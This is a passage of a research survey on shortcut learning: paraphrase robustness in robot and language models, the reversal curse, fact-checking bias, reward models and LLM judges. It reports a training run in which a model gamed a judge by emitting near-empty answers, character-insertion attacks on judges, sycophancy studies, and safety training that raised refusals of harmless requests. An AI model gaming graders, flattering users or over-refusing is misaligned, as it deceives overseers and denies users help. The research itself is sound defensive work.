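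Language models from a single company wrote and checked every paraphrase, including the held-out ones, so the policy may have learned to handle those models' rewordings better than people's. One of the researchers also judged that 32% of the test paraphrases changed the task. Excluding these barely changed the measured losses, but instructions written by people would be a stronger test.

### Whether the policy still reads the instruction

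To check that OpenVLA hadn't simply stopped reading, Li and colleagues gave it the instruction for a different task while leaving the scene and the criterion for success unchanged. They define the share of success that depends on the instruction as

(success with the correct instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the correct instruction.

For OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, this share was 97% both before and after training on paraphrases. LIBERO-Goal is a stricter test because all ten tasks take place in the same scene, so only the instruction identifies the goal. Rewording the instructions there lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 36.8 points before training on paraphrases and by 4.0 points after. Its success rate with a wrong instruction stayed at zero, so it had become less sensitive to wording without ignoring the text.

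Other policies do ignore the instruction. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT retrieved the right object in 96% of runs even when the instruction named a different one, because the scene usually reveals the task. The instruction accounted for only 2% of its success, and paraphrases had no detectable effect. On a paraphrase test alone, the policy would have looked robust. Across three policies and four suites, Li and colleagues found a detectable loss from paraphrases only where success depended heavily on the instruction.

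Their check shows that the policy uses the instruction, but not how precisely the policy understands it. With only ten tasks in a suite, a policy could succeed by matching an instruction to the most similar known task, perhaps from a few key words. The check also doesn't measure whether the policy carries out the other task instead.

Raghavan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* by pairing paraphrases with minimal changes of goal. For LIBERO-Goal, they changed one part of each instruction, such as the object or its destination, so the policy had to do something different in the same scene. A policy gets credit for switching only if it achieves the new goal and not the original one.

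All eight methods tested for teaching a robot tasks one after another did worse on paraphrases than on the original wording, which was the only wording used in training. Over the course of training, the best method averaged 78.3% success with the original instructions and 70.3% with paraphrases. At the end of training, it switched goals correctly in only about 22% of runs and still achieved the original goal in 45%. Another method lost only 1.6 points to paraphrases, but it succeeded in just 7% of runs with the original wording, so the small drop is weak evidence that it handles paraphrases well.

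Some failures may come from limited skill, since the policies had not practised all the new goals. The study also didn't train policies on paraphrases, so it doesn't show whether such training helps or hurts when the goal changes. Testing Li and colleagues' paraphrase-trained policies on the same goal changes would show whether they distinguish similar instructions or only match each one to a familiar task.

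### How many phrasings a model needs

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context VLA*, measured how the benefit depends on the number of phrasings. Their method adds a short description of the positions of the gripper and relevant objects to a robot policy's input. They trained versions of the policy with 1, 3, 6, 12, 24 or 48 templates for wording the same facts. Success with the original instructions was near its maximum with very few templates, but success with reworded instructions kept rising until there were about 24.

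With a single template, the policy succeeded in 95.8% of runs using the original instructions and 77.2% of runs using reworded ones. With the full variety of templates, the figures were 97.4% and 94.6%. Developers who tested only the original wording would have little reason to write more than a few templates.

However, the templates varied the scene description, while the test reworded the instruction. The gain may mean that training on varied descriptions helped the policy understand reworded instructions. But a program extracts the object names from the instruction and puts them in the description, so the policy could also have handled the rewording by relying on the description instead. Yang and colleagues don't report a test with wrong instructions, which could help distinguish these explanations.

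The figure of 24 is therefore not a general rule. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) used 20 paraphrases for each of 40 robot instructions. Without them, the model scored 12.3 points lower on reworded instructions and the same on six tests of other changes. The paraphrases helped only with language, but the study doesn't show whether fewer would have been enough.

When a model learns a fact through a single phrasing, transfer to other phrasings can depend on shared words. *User as Engram* (2026) stored facts about a user by making small changes to a model's weights, each tied to one phrasing. Across four facts, the model answered correctly for half of 20 other phrasings, mainly those that ended in the same words as the original. For example, a fact tied to "my favorite spice is" did not transfer to "I love the spice". Storing each fact under all five of its other phrasings raised the score on those phrasings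 to 100%, but they were then no longer held out, so this result doesn't show that the facts transfer to unseen phrasings.

### Factual questions

Paraphrase training also somewhat helps language models that answer factual questions. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write difficult paraphrases of questions. The small model earns a reward when a paraphrase differs from the others and causes a second model to answer wrongly, but it earns nothing if a judge model decides that the paraphrase changed the question's meaning.

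These paraphrases caused errors even in much larger models. Among questions from the SimpleQuestions dataset that GPT-5 had answered correctly, a single paraphrase led to a wrong answer 9.9% of the time, and at least one of five paraphrases did so for 26.0% of questions. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 40.1% and 86.7%. These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary rewordings, because the generator searches for difficult wordings.

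Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on paraphrases of SimpleQuestions items. They tested it on that dataset and on PopQA, another set of factual questions, using up to eight paraphrases of each question from several generators. The table shows the share of questions, before and after training, for which the model answered every paraphrase correctly and the share for which it answered at least one correctly.

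| Test questions | Generator of test paraphrases | Every paraphrase right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | Hallucination-R1 | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| SimpleQuestions | DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% |
| SimpleQuestions | Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3% → 18.7% | 41.2% → 35.9% |
| PopQA | Hallucination-R1 | 3.8% → 8.1% | 24.3% → 23.0% |
| PopQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.1% → 10.6% | 26.5% → 24.5% |
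| PopQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 11.1% | 26.2% → 24.1% |

The gains carried over to another dataset, PopQA, and to paraphrases from other generators, so the model had not just adapted to Hallucination-R1's paraphrasing style. The PopQA results are more convincing because the training questions came from SimpleQuestions.

Training mostly made the model's answers more consistent across paraphrases. Among the PopQA questions that it got right in at least one wording, the share it got right in every wording rose from 23% to 43% with DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases. The share of individual PopQA paraphrases answered correctly rose by only 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points, depending on the paraphrase generator. The model also stopped giving some correct answers that it had previously given for at least one wording.

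The baseline is the original Qwen3-8B, not a copy fine-tuned on the unaltered questions, so some of the steadiness could come from practice at short factual answers. Li and colleagues' robot experiment controls for this better.

### Safety training with templates

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (*How I Aligned Your Model*, 2026) used templates to produce safety training data in 44 languages. They replaced the harmful part of a request with a slot, translated the rest, and filled the slot with either harmful or harmless content. The harmless versions are counterexamples to the rule that requests of a certain form are always dangerous. Each template also has two paraphrases.

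The seven existing models were almost as safe on the paraphrased templates as on the main ones. On requests from one source, all seven gave unsafe answers more often to the paraphrased templates, by up to 3.7 points, but on simpler, more direct requests from another source they did not. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase mostly restates a direct request but can change the framing of an elaborate one. The comparison doesn't include the models they trained, so it doesn't establish whether training on the templates closes the gap.

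Training greatly reduced unsafe answers to requests made with the same method as the training data, including requests in languages absent from that data. The evidence from outside tests is weaker. For an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 15.9% to 2.0% on one set of template requests, but it went from 0.8% to 0.5% on one outside test and from 4.4% to 6.1% on another. The model had less room to improve on the outside tests because its rates there were already low, but these results don't confirm the large gain.

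Some models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. Olmo-3-7B refused 2.7% of the harmless versions in that set before training and 19.8% afterwards. Despite the counterexamples, it may have partly learned to refuse requests of a certain form. But human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable.

### Familiar and unfamiliar instructions

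Concern about wording grew with *instruction tuning*, which trains a language model on many tasks described in plain language. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) collected 319 new instructions from graduate students in language processing. Five models lost between 2.2 and 5.6 points of accuracy on average when given the new instructions instead of ones from their training. One of the five, the 11-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5, did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar instruction for the right one.

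Training on paraphrases alone did not fix models' trouble with unfamiliar phrasings. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Flan-T5 on instructions reworded by GPT-4, its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 51.9% to 42.3% with unfamiliar instructions and from 56.1% to 48.2% with familiar ones. They did not fine-tune a control on the original instructions, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused the drop. Training only a small added component, with a penalty for answering paraphrases differently, raised accuracy with unfamiliar instructions from 51.9% to 53.7%. Li and colleagues added a similar penalty to their robot training, but it did not measurably improve on training with paraphrases alone.

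Later models can do better on ordinary rewordings. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) combined a reasoning model with an instruction-tuned one and tested the merged model on 600 paraphrases of 200 instructions from IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether a model followed each instruction. The merged model was about as accurate on the paraphrases as on the originals. The paraphrases were written by GPT-4o and were not designed to be difficult, which may be why this result looks so much better than those from Hallucination-R1.

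### Making stored facts retrievable

Rewording can also affect whether a model can use what it has memorised. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birth city and an employer. They pretrained small language models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

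Models trained on one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, memorised the text but could answer almost none of the test questions. Larger models and longer training didn't help. Accuracy rose sharply when each person had several biographies with different wording or sentence order.

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. Without rewording, the model stored a person's facts across many words of the biography. With rewording, it stored them almost entirely on the person's name, which is usually all a question supplies. This difference makes sense if a model learns whatever reliably predicts the next word. In a fixed biography, all the preceding text predicts the employer, but in reworded ones the name is the most reliable cue.

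Rewording some people's biographies also improved the model's accuracy on people who had only one biography. Memorising the extra wordings would not have helped with these people, so the rewordings had evidently changed how the model stored facts in general, at least for biographies of this kind.

Later work supports the benefit but finds that it depends on the conditions. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that five versions of each text were enough in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Its own experiments used 200 to 300 short generated documents per subject in each language, to resemble the way facts appear in natural text.

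*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) finds that paraphrases helped models with at least 7 billion parameters but slightly harmed a model with 1 billion. When a larger model saw the same text more than about 20 times, it got worse at questions that required inference, and paraphrases delayed this decline until about 40 exposures. Using larger batches, which means processing more examples at once, had much the same effect, so part of the benefit comes from preventing overfitting. Preventing overfitting explains less well why paraphrases also improved recall of the facts themselves, since larger batches mostly did not improve it.

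Some of the benefit of paraphrase data may not require rewording. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) randomly replace some input words during training while keeping the original text as the target. They report that this reduces the need for paraphrases when teaching a model new facts. Random replacements don't preserve meaning, so this method can't work by showing the model several ways to say the same thing. It probably helps by making the exact preceding words a less reliable cue.

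*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports on rewording training data for a large production model. Rewording the most useful factual sources, including online encyclopedias, did not bring the expected gains in longer training runs. Extending the rewording to a broader collection of web documents raised accuracy on one set of difficult questions by about 3 points in a short run. The paper lists rewording and better document selection among the largest contributors to the final model's improvement on factual questions.

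### The reversal curse

Paraphrases can fail completely when they all leave the same feature of the text unchanged. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about fictitious people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For each of 30 facts, the training data included 30 paraphrases, all with the name before the description. Another 30 facts had the description first. The researchers then asked the model about both sets in new words.

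| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Training on paraphrases taught the model to answer differently worded questions, but only in the trained order. In the reverse order, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. The gap between 50.0% and 96.7% exists partly because a name is easier to match exactly than a description.

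The training data also included other facts in both orders, in case the model could learn from them that such statements are reversible, but this didn't help. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, by contrast, varied biographies of some people did help the model answer questions about others. A model that generalises across one kind of variation may therefore not generalise across another.

Language models can easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so the failure concerns facts learned in training. Berglund and colleagues found signs of the same problem with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33% of those cases. This evidence is more tentative because the researchers could not inspect GPT-4's training data.

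Training on both orders largely fixes the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both normal and reverse order, keeping the words within names and other chosen phrases in their original order. These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made accuracy in the two directions nearly equal. The study attributes the curse to left-to-right training rather than a failure to understand inverse relations.

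Reversing the order doesn't always produce a valid paraphrase, however. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), which studies models that don't generate text from left to right, defines the task more carefully. If A has relation R to B, then B has the inverse relation R⁻¹ to A. "Ann is Ben's mother" implies that Ben is Ann's child, but not that Ben is Ann's mother. A model that learned to ignore order would make the same mistake BERT made on HANS when subject and object were swapped.

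## Fact-checking models, reward models and language-model judges

Some models grade text, for example by judging whether evidence supports a claim or how good an answer is. A shortcut in such a model can affect other models, because developers use its grades to train them, and they learn to produce whatever earns a high grade.

### Verdicts from the claim alone

The labels in the fact-checking dataset FEVER depend on evidence from Wikipedia, so a classifier that reads only the claim should have to guess. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone, and it labelled 61.7% correctly, compared with 33.3% for always choosing one label. A leading system that read the evidence scored only about eight points higher.

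FEVER's annotators made false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. In the training data, claims containing "did not" were labeled "refuted" 83% of the time, and those containing "failed to" 88% of the time. A classifier that sees only the claim, without the evidence, could also use facts learned in pretraining, but these seem to matter less than the wording. A simpler classifier scored 57.3% with pretrained word representations and 54.1% with random ones.

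Classifiers benefit from the evidence. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa scored 61.5% when trained on claims alone and 88.9% when trained with evidence as well. But this does not show that a model uses the evidence when the wording of the claim already suggests an answer.

To test that, Schuster and colleagues built a *symmetric test set*. For each original claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and second evidence that state a contrary fact, then paired each claim with each piece of evidence to make four combinations. The table shows a shortened example.

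| Claim | Evidence: "Roth is an English actor" | Evidence: "Roth is an American actor" |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | supported | refuted |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | refuted | supported |

Each claim appears once with each label, and so does each piece of evidence. A classifier that reads only the claim or only the evidence therefore gets exactly half of the pairs right. The set has 956 pairs, made from 239 original pairs.

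Three classifiers that scored between 81% and 86% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims scored between 56% and 59% on the new pairs. The leading system must still have used the evidence some of the time, because it scored 58.7% and would have scored 33% using only the claim. The researchers chose original pairs that this system had labelled correctly, so without the evidence it would have got only one of the three new pairs right in each group of four.

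Schuster and colleagues then gave more weight to training examples in which a giveaway phrase has an unusual label. This raised BERT's score on the new pairs from 58.3% to 61.6% and lowered its FEVER score from 86.2% to 84.6%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) compares several methods that change the training objective instead of the data, and the best reached 66.3% on the symmetric set.

### The same claim with opposite evidence

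A larger improvement came from new training data. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, built a dataset called VitaminC from revisions to Wikipedia. For example, one revision changed the sales of Toyota's Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. Annotators wrote two claims for it, which amount to the following:

- Prius sales were below 5 million (supported by the old sentence, refuted by the new one).
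- Prius sales were above 5 million (refuted by the old sentence, supported by the new one).

Each claim is paired with two versions of the evidence, and the correct label always differs between them. A classifier that uses only the claim gives the same answer for both pairs, so it can be right on at most one, whatever cues the claim contains, including cues that nobody has noticed. A cue that depends on both texts could still work. For example, high word overlap would have signalled support if the annotators had copied exact figures and phrases, so they avoided doing this where they could.

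Annotators examined about 305,000 revised Wikipedia sentences, found a factual change in 107,000 of them, and wrote claims that yielded about 326,000 claim-evidence pairs. Wikipedia's editors made these revisions for their own reasons, so the revisions should contain fewer of the patterns that appear when people edit text to reverse a label. Annotators made another 163,000 pairs by editing FEVER's evidence by hand, so those pairs lack this advantage.

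The table shows accuracy in percent for ALBERT-xlarge, a relative of BERT, after training on different data.

| Test | FEVER only | FEVER and MultiNLI | FEVER and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.5 | 96.8 | 96.1 |
| VitaminC, real revisions | 58.6 | 61.2 | 88.9 |
| Symmetric test set | 87.1 | 89.8 | 94.8 |
| Claims written to defeat FEVER models | 72.6 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| Adversarial NLI | 36.0 | 37.7 | 40.3 |

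The hand-edited part of VitaminC uses the same method as the symmetric set, so the symmetric set is not independent of VitaminC. ALBERT also did well on the symmetric set after training on FEVER alone, so the earlier failures must have depended partly on the model or the training set-up.

The last two rows are better evidence. Research teams wrote the claims in the fourth row to break FEVER-trained models, and crowd workers wrote the adversarial NLI items to mislead NLI and fact-checking models. Adding VitaminC improved accuracy on these tests by 8.4 and 4.3 points. Adding MultiNLI lowered the first score and raised the second by only 1.6 points, so VitaminC's gains were not just the result of more data. When Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay kept the training set at 100,000 examples and replaced more and more of FEVER with VitaminC, accuracy on the harder fact-checking tests kept rising. The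 benefit therefore extends beyond tests built from pairs, though 40.3% on adversarial NLI is still close to the 33% expected from guessing.

VitaminC teaches a model to judge whether evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. A model trained on FEVER alone changed its verdict on 64.6% of claims when given contrasting evidence, and one trained on both FEVER and VitaminC did so on 90.9%. Some of the contrasting evidence is fictional, so the model learns to call a true claim "refuted" whenever the supplied sentence contradicts it. This is correct for checking a claim against a source, but it doesn't protect against a false source.

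### Judges that accept empty answers

Developers now often use language models as judges. In one kind of training, the judge sees a question, a reference answer and a model's response, and the model earns a reward if the judge decides that the response matches the reference. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was easy to fool. The model stopped solving problems and wrote little more than "Thought process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

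They then tested a range of judges on ten responses that contained no answer. Four were punctuation marks or a blank space, and six were phrases that open a solution, including the word "Solution" in four languages. On average across five sets of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of these responses, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%.

The researchers suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare their own solution with the reference, so the response hardly affects the verdict. Results from removing the question from the prompt support this explanation for mathematics. On grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero. On NaturalReasoning, a set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must also contribute. Asking judges to reason step by step and taking a majority vote did not reliably reduce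 acceptance. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate to 50.9% but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues added counterexamples to an existing set of 160,000 graded responses. They had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it "no". A typical counterexample is a statement that the solver needs to find the median, with no further work. The table shows how often judges built on Qwen2.5-7B accepted the ten empty responses.

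| Training | Average | Worst response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| 160,000 graded responses | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 truncated solutions | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The second row, which is close to a matched control, shows that ordinary judge training had already removed most of the weakness, although the untrained model also had a different prompt. The counterexamples account for only the fall in acceptance from 1.1% to 0.1%. Nearly all of that fall came from NaturalReasoning, where acceptance dropped from 5.2% to 0.7%.

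Zhao and colleagues kept all ten test responses out of the training data, so the repair extended to cues the judge had not trained on, including punctuation and words in other languages. It also did not make the judge reject too much. The judge's agreement with people was 0.90, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 for the control. But none of the ten responses contains an answer, so a judge could reject them all by checking for a final answer. That rule is sensible, but it would not catch a complete, well-presented solution that is wrong. The researchers also found several phrases similar to their original ones that GPT-4o often accepted, but they did not test the repaired judge on them.

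Later work describes other cues that mislead judges. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) lists short strings of tokens, many of them fragments of code or formatting, that can flip a judge's yes-or-no decision. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that insert extra characters inside words to disrupt a judge's recognition of harmful content. Training on truncated solutions would probably do little against these insertion attacks, which work quite differently from empty answers.

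### Edits that always lose

Reward models usually give each answer a score instead of a yes or no, and they learn from pairs of answers in which people preferred one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features that such models may overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user.

The test required pairs of answers that differ in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The test compared these two rewrites and left out the original. Because both came from the same rewriting model, a reward model could not tell them apart just by detecting machine-edited text.

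The preferences may come partly from the training data, where people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one. But on the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. The models had apparently learned stronger preferences from modest patterns in the data.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then made 500 to 1,000 counterexamples per feature. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the answer people had rejected. The table shows, in percentage points, how fine-tuning on these pairs changed the reward models. The last column includes 95% intervals.

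| Feature | Change in preference for the answer with the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Training on the counterexamples reduced the models' preference for every feature, but it clearly improved their agreement with people only for vagueness and jargon. Before training, the models favoured lists as much as people did, and favoured answers that agreed with the user less than people did. Training lowered both preferences, moving them away from people's, although the intervals are wide enough that the extra disagreement could be due to chance.

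The design of the data makes this likely. In every new pair, the answer with the feature is the worse one, so a model can fit the pairs by treating the feature as a fault. Lists are sometimes the best format, but a model can learn when to prefer them only if the better answer in some pairs has a list. For lists and jargon, the researchers also added 250 ordinary examples, which may have reduced the problem.

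The study's test pairs use the same five features and rewriting instructions as its training pairs, so the improvements do not show whether a model trained against jargon would also resist, say, a confident tone. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed, so the training did little damage to their general performance.

### Reward models and rewording

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on transformed RewardBench items. The 28 transformations, which included paraphrases, typos, added quotation marks and irrelevant text, should not change which answer is better.

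In RewardBench's mathematics items, every correct solution has its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one has it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, which shows that some of its original accuracy depended on the format of the answer.

They then trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. Paraphrases were the only transformation in the training data, so the other 27 were held out. The table compares this model with one trained the standard way. The last column gives the accuracy lost, in points, under transformations other than paraphrase.

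| RewardBench category | Accuracy on ordinary items | Accuracy on transformed items | Loss under held-out transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.9 → 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 17.1 → 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.1 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 21.9 → 16.6 |

The drop in accuracy on transformed items shrank in every category, so the effect of training carried over to changes the model had not seen. In the safety category, however, the drop shrank only because the trained model was less accurate on ordinary items, and it was also less accurate on transformed ones. In the other three categories, accuracy on transformed items rose by 3 to 4 points.

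Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples helped less than the penalty did. In chat, for example, it reduced the loss under held-out transformations only to 12.7 points.

The reward models of Srivastava and colleagues provide a test with even less overlap. The added training pairs either change one relevant quality of an answer or match two answers with an irrelevant question, and none targets a surface feature. The researchers mainly kept the new pairs that were difficult for an ordinary reward model.

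They tested the resulting model on a reconstruction of reWordBench with 23 transformations. In their main experiment, it beat both an ordinary reward model and RRM, another method that trains on added pairs, on 21 of the 23. Much of this advantage reflects better judgement in general. The table gives average accuracy from a second experiment, in which the openly available model Gemma-3-27B wrote the edits. The last column is calculated from the other two.

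| Reward model | RewardBench | Transformed items | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.6% | 60.0% | 25.6% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 21.6% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 85.2% | 67.9% | 20.3% |

Their model is the most accurate on both kinds of item, but it loses almost as large a share of its accuracy as RRM does. Training it to recognise quality made it better at choosing answers but not much less sensitive to irrelevant changes.

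Srivastava and colleagues also compared ways of teaching invariance. Every model trained with pairs that should receive equal scores did better than the one trained only on changes of quality. Pairs with an irrelevant question gave the best results on ordinary items. Rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content, while keeping the worse answer's style, gave the best results on transformed items. Paraphrases were not the best on either test, and the researchers suggest that a paraphrase can accidentally change an answer's quality and does not vary style as real answers do.

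### Variety in the training data of safety detectors

Safety detectors are classifiers that flag toxic, unfaithful or otherwise bad outputs. Well-trained models rarely produce such outputs, so developers often have to generate training examples. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (May 2026), Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues examined which generated examples make a good detector.

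Their main method, *activation steering*, changes a language model's internal activations as it writes:

h ← h + λv,

where h is the activation, v is a direction associated with a concept such as toxicity, and λ is the strength of the change. They replaced every bad example in a detector's training set with steered text, kept the original good examples, and tested the detector on real responses. As a baseline, they asked a model to write bad examples in the ordinary way, with a prompt.

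Because all of the bad examples and none of the good ones come from the generator, a detector could learn to recognise the generator's style. This new shortcut would be useless on real responses. The study did not test for it directly, but the results are consistent with it. The best steered data beat prompting for three of the four concepts, but only 41 of the 136 steering configurations beat it.

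Stronger steering produced text that fitted the concept better but was less coherent and usually more repetitive across examples. Text that fitted the concept better also tended to result in worse detectors. The correlation between fit and detector quality was −0.57 for unfaithful answers and −0.41 for excessive agreement with the user.

Deshpande and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a configuration by a score that combines fit, coherence and diversity. The table shows how strongly different scores correlated with detector quality across 28 configurations per concept.

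| Score | Agreement with the user | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fit and coherence | +0.38 | −0.05 |
| Fit, coherence and variety of phrases | +0.43 | +0.27 |

Including diversity helped only moderately, and for unfaithfulness, coherence alone was a better predictor, with a correlation of +0.60. The combined score did better in a further experiment on unfaithfulness, which steered one layer of the model at a time, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.65. Diversity changed along with steering strength in these experiments, so the correlations cannot establish that more varied examples alone would improve a detector.

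## Training language models to ignore the user's opinion

Both the models that grade answers and the models that write them can favour flattery. When a user states an opinion, agreeing with it is a shortcut that often leads to the right answer, because people are often right, but fails whenever they are wrong. Balancing the opinions removed this shortcut in Matton and colleagues' mathematics task, but they tested only the opinion sentences used in training.

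### Claims with a random opinion attached

In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested a general remedy for sycophancy on Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models trained to follow instructions. They first measured how often models agreed with the user, using two kinds of question. The first kind had no correct answer. A user gave a short biography that revealed their views, then asked about politics, philosophy or language research. Larger models repeated the user's view more often than smaller ones, and instruction tuning increased the tendency at every size.

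The second kind used 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Wei and colleagues multiplied each true sum by a random number between 100,000 and a million so that the models could easily tell the result was wrong. All but the smallest model rejected nearly every false sum when the user gave no opinion. But all the models tended to agree with a false sum when a user who claimed to be a professor of mathematics agreed with it.

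The training data contained no arithmetic. The researchers made it as follows:

1. They took a labelled example from one of 17 public datasets. For instance, "this movie is great" has the label "positive sentiment".
2. They turned it into a claim. A true claim joins the text and its label with "is", and a false claim joins them with "is not".
3. They invented a user with a random name, age and university, who agreed or disagreed with the claim at random.
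4. They asked whether the model agreed with the claim. The correct answer depended only on whether the claim was true.
5. They asked the model about the same claim without the user, and discarded the example if the model got it wrong.

The last step matters because the correct answers are effectively random for a model that cannot tell whether a claim is true. Such a model may learn to answer at random whenever a user states an opinion.

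Wei and colleagues filtered 100,000 examples in this way for each model, mixed the remaining examples with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of five to one, and trained each model for 1,000 steps. The table shows the results. The middle column gives how much less often the model's answers matched the user's view on questions with no correct answer.

| Parameters | Fall in answers matching the user | False sums when the user agrees with them |
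|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8.8% | agrees with all of them |
| 62 billion | 4.7% | rejects nearly all |
| 62 billion, with further pretraining | 10.0% | rejects nearly all |
| 540 billion | between 4.7% and 8.8% | rejects nearly all |

The three larger models transferred what they had learned from language tasks to arithmetic. Filtering was important for this. The first 62-billion-parameter model was almost always right on the false sums when the data was filtered, but behaved erratically when it wasn't. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than two points.

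The improvement on questions with no correct answer was much smaller and depended partly on the form of the prompt. All the training prompts used one template. Sycophancy fell most on the false sums and the questions about language research, whose prompts resemble that template. It fell less on the philosophy and politics questions, whose prompts differ more from it. Training beyond 1,000 steps gradually made the models more sycophantic again on these questions.

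### If the user is always wrong

A simpler design that included only users who are wrong would let a model get every training example right by contradicting the user, without judging the claim. More generally, if users are right in a share q of the examples, contradicting them is correct in a share 1 − q. The user's opinion carries no information about the claim only when q is one-half. If q is 0.2, a user's support for a claim divides the odds that it is true by four, so a model that is unsure about the claim does better by disagreeing with the user.

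The table shows how several rules would score on three sets of examples. The first two sets use unfiltered claims like those Wei and colleagues wrote. The third is their test of false sums, in which the user always agrees with the false sum.

| Rule | Training, user always wrong | Training, user right half the time | Test on false sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the user | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Contradict the user | 100% | 50% | 100% |
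| Reject every claim | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Reject claims that say "is not", accept the rest | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge the claim | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Wei and colleagues trained their models with the balanced design in the middle column, which did not reward contradicting the user. Their test, however, used only false sums that the user agreed with, so a model could pass it by contradicting the user or by rejecting every claim. True sums would have exposed both rules, but the researchers left them out because the models could not reliably recognise true sums even when the user gave no opinion. It is easier to see that 49 + 48 is not two million than to see that it is 97. The near-perfect scores therefore show that the larger models stopped following the user, but not that they could judge sums in general.

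The fourth row describes a new shortcut in the training data. Every true claim joins the text to its label with "is", and every false claim uses "is not", so a model can answer correctly from that wording alone. The false sums contain no "is not", so a model that relied on this rule would accept all of them. The smallest model did accept them all, with or without filtering. Wei and colleagues suggest that it was too small to know which claims were true, since it scored close to chance on the training claims even when no opinion was given. The shortcut and the model's size could both explain the result, because a cue in the wording would help most when a model cannot judge the claims. The larger models rejected the sums, so they cannot have relied on this rule alone.

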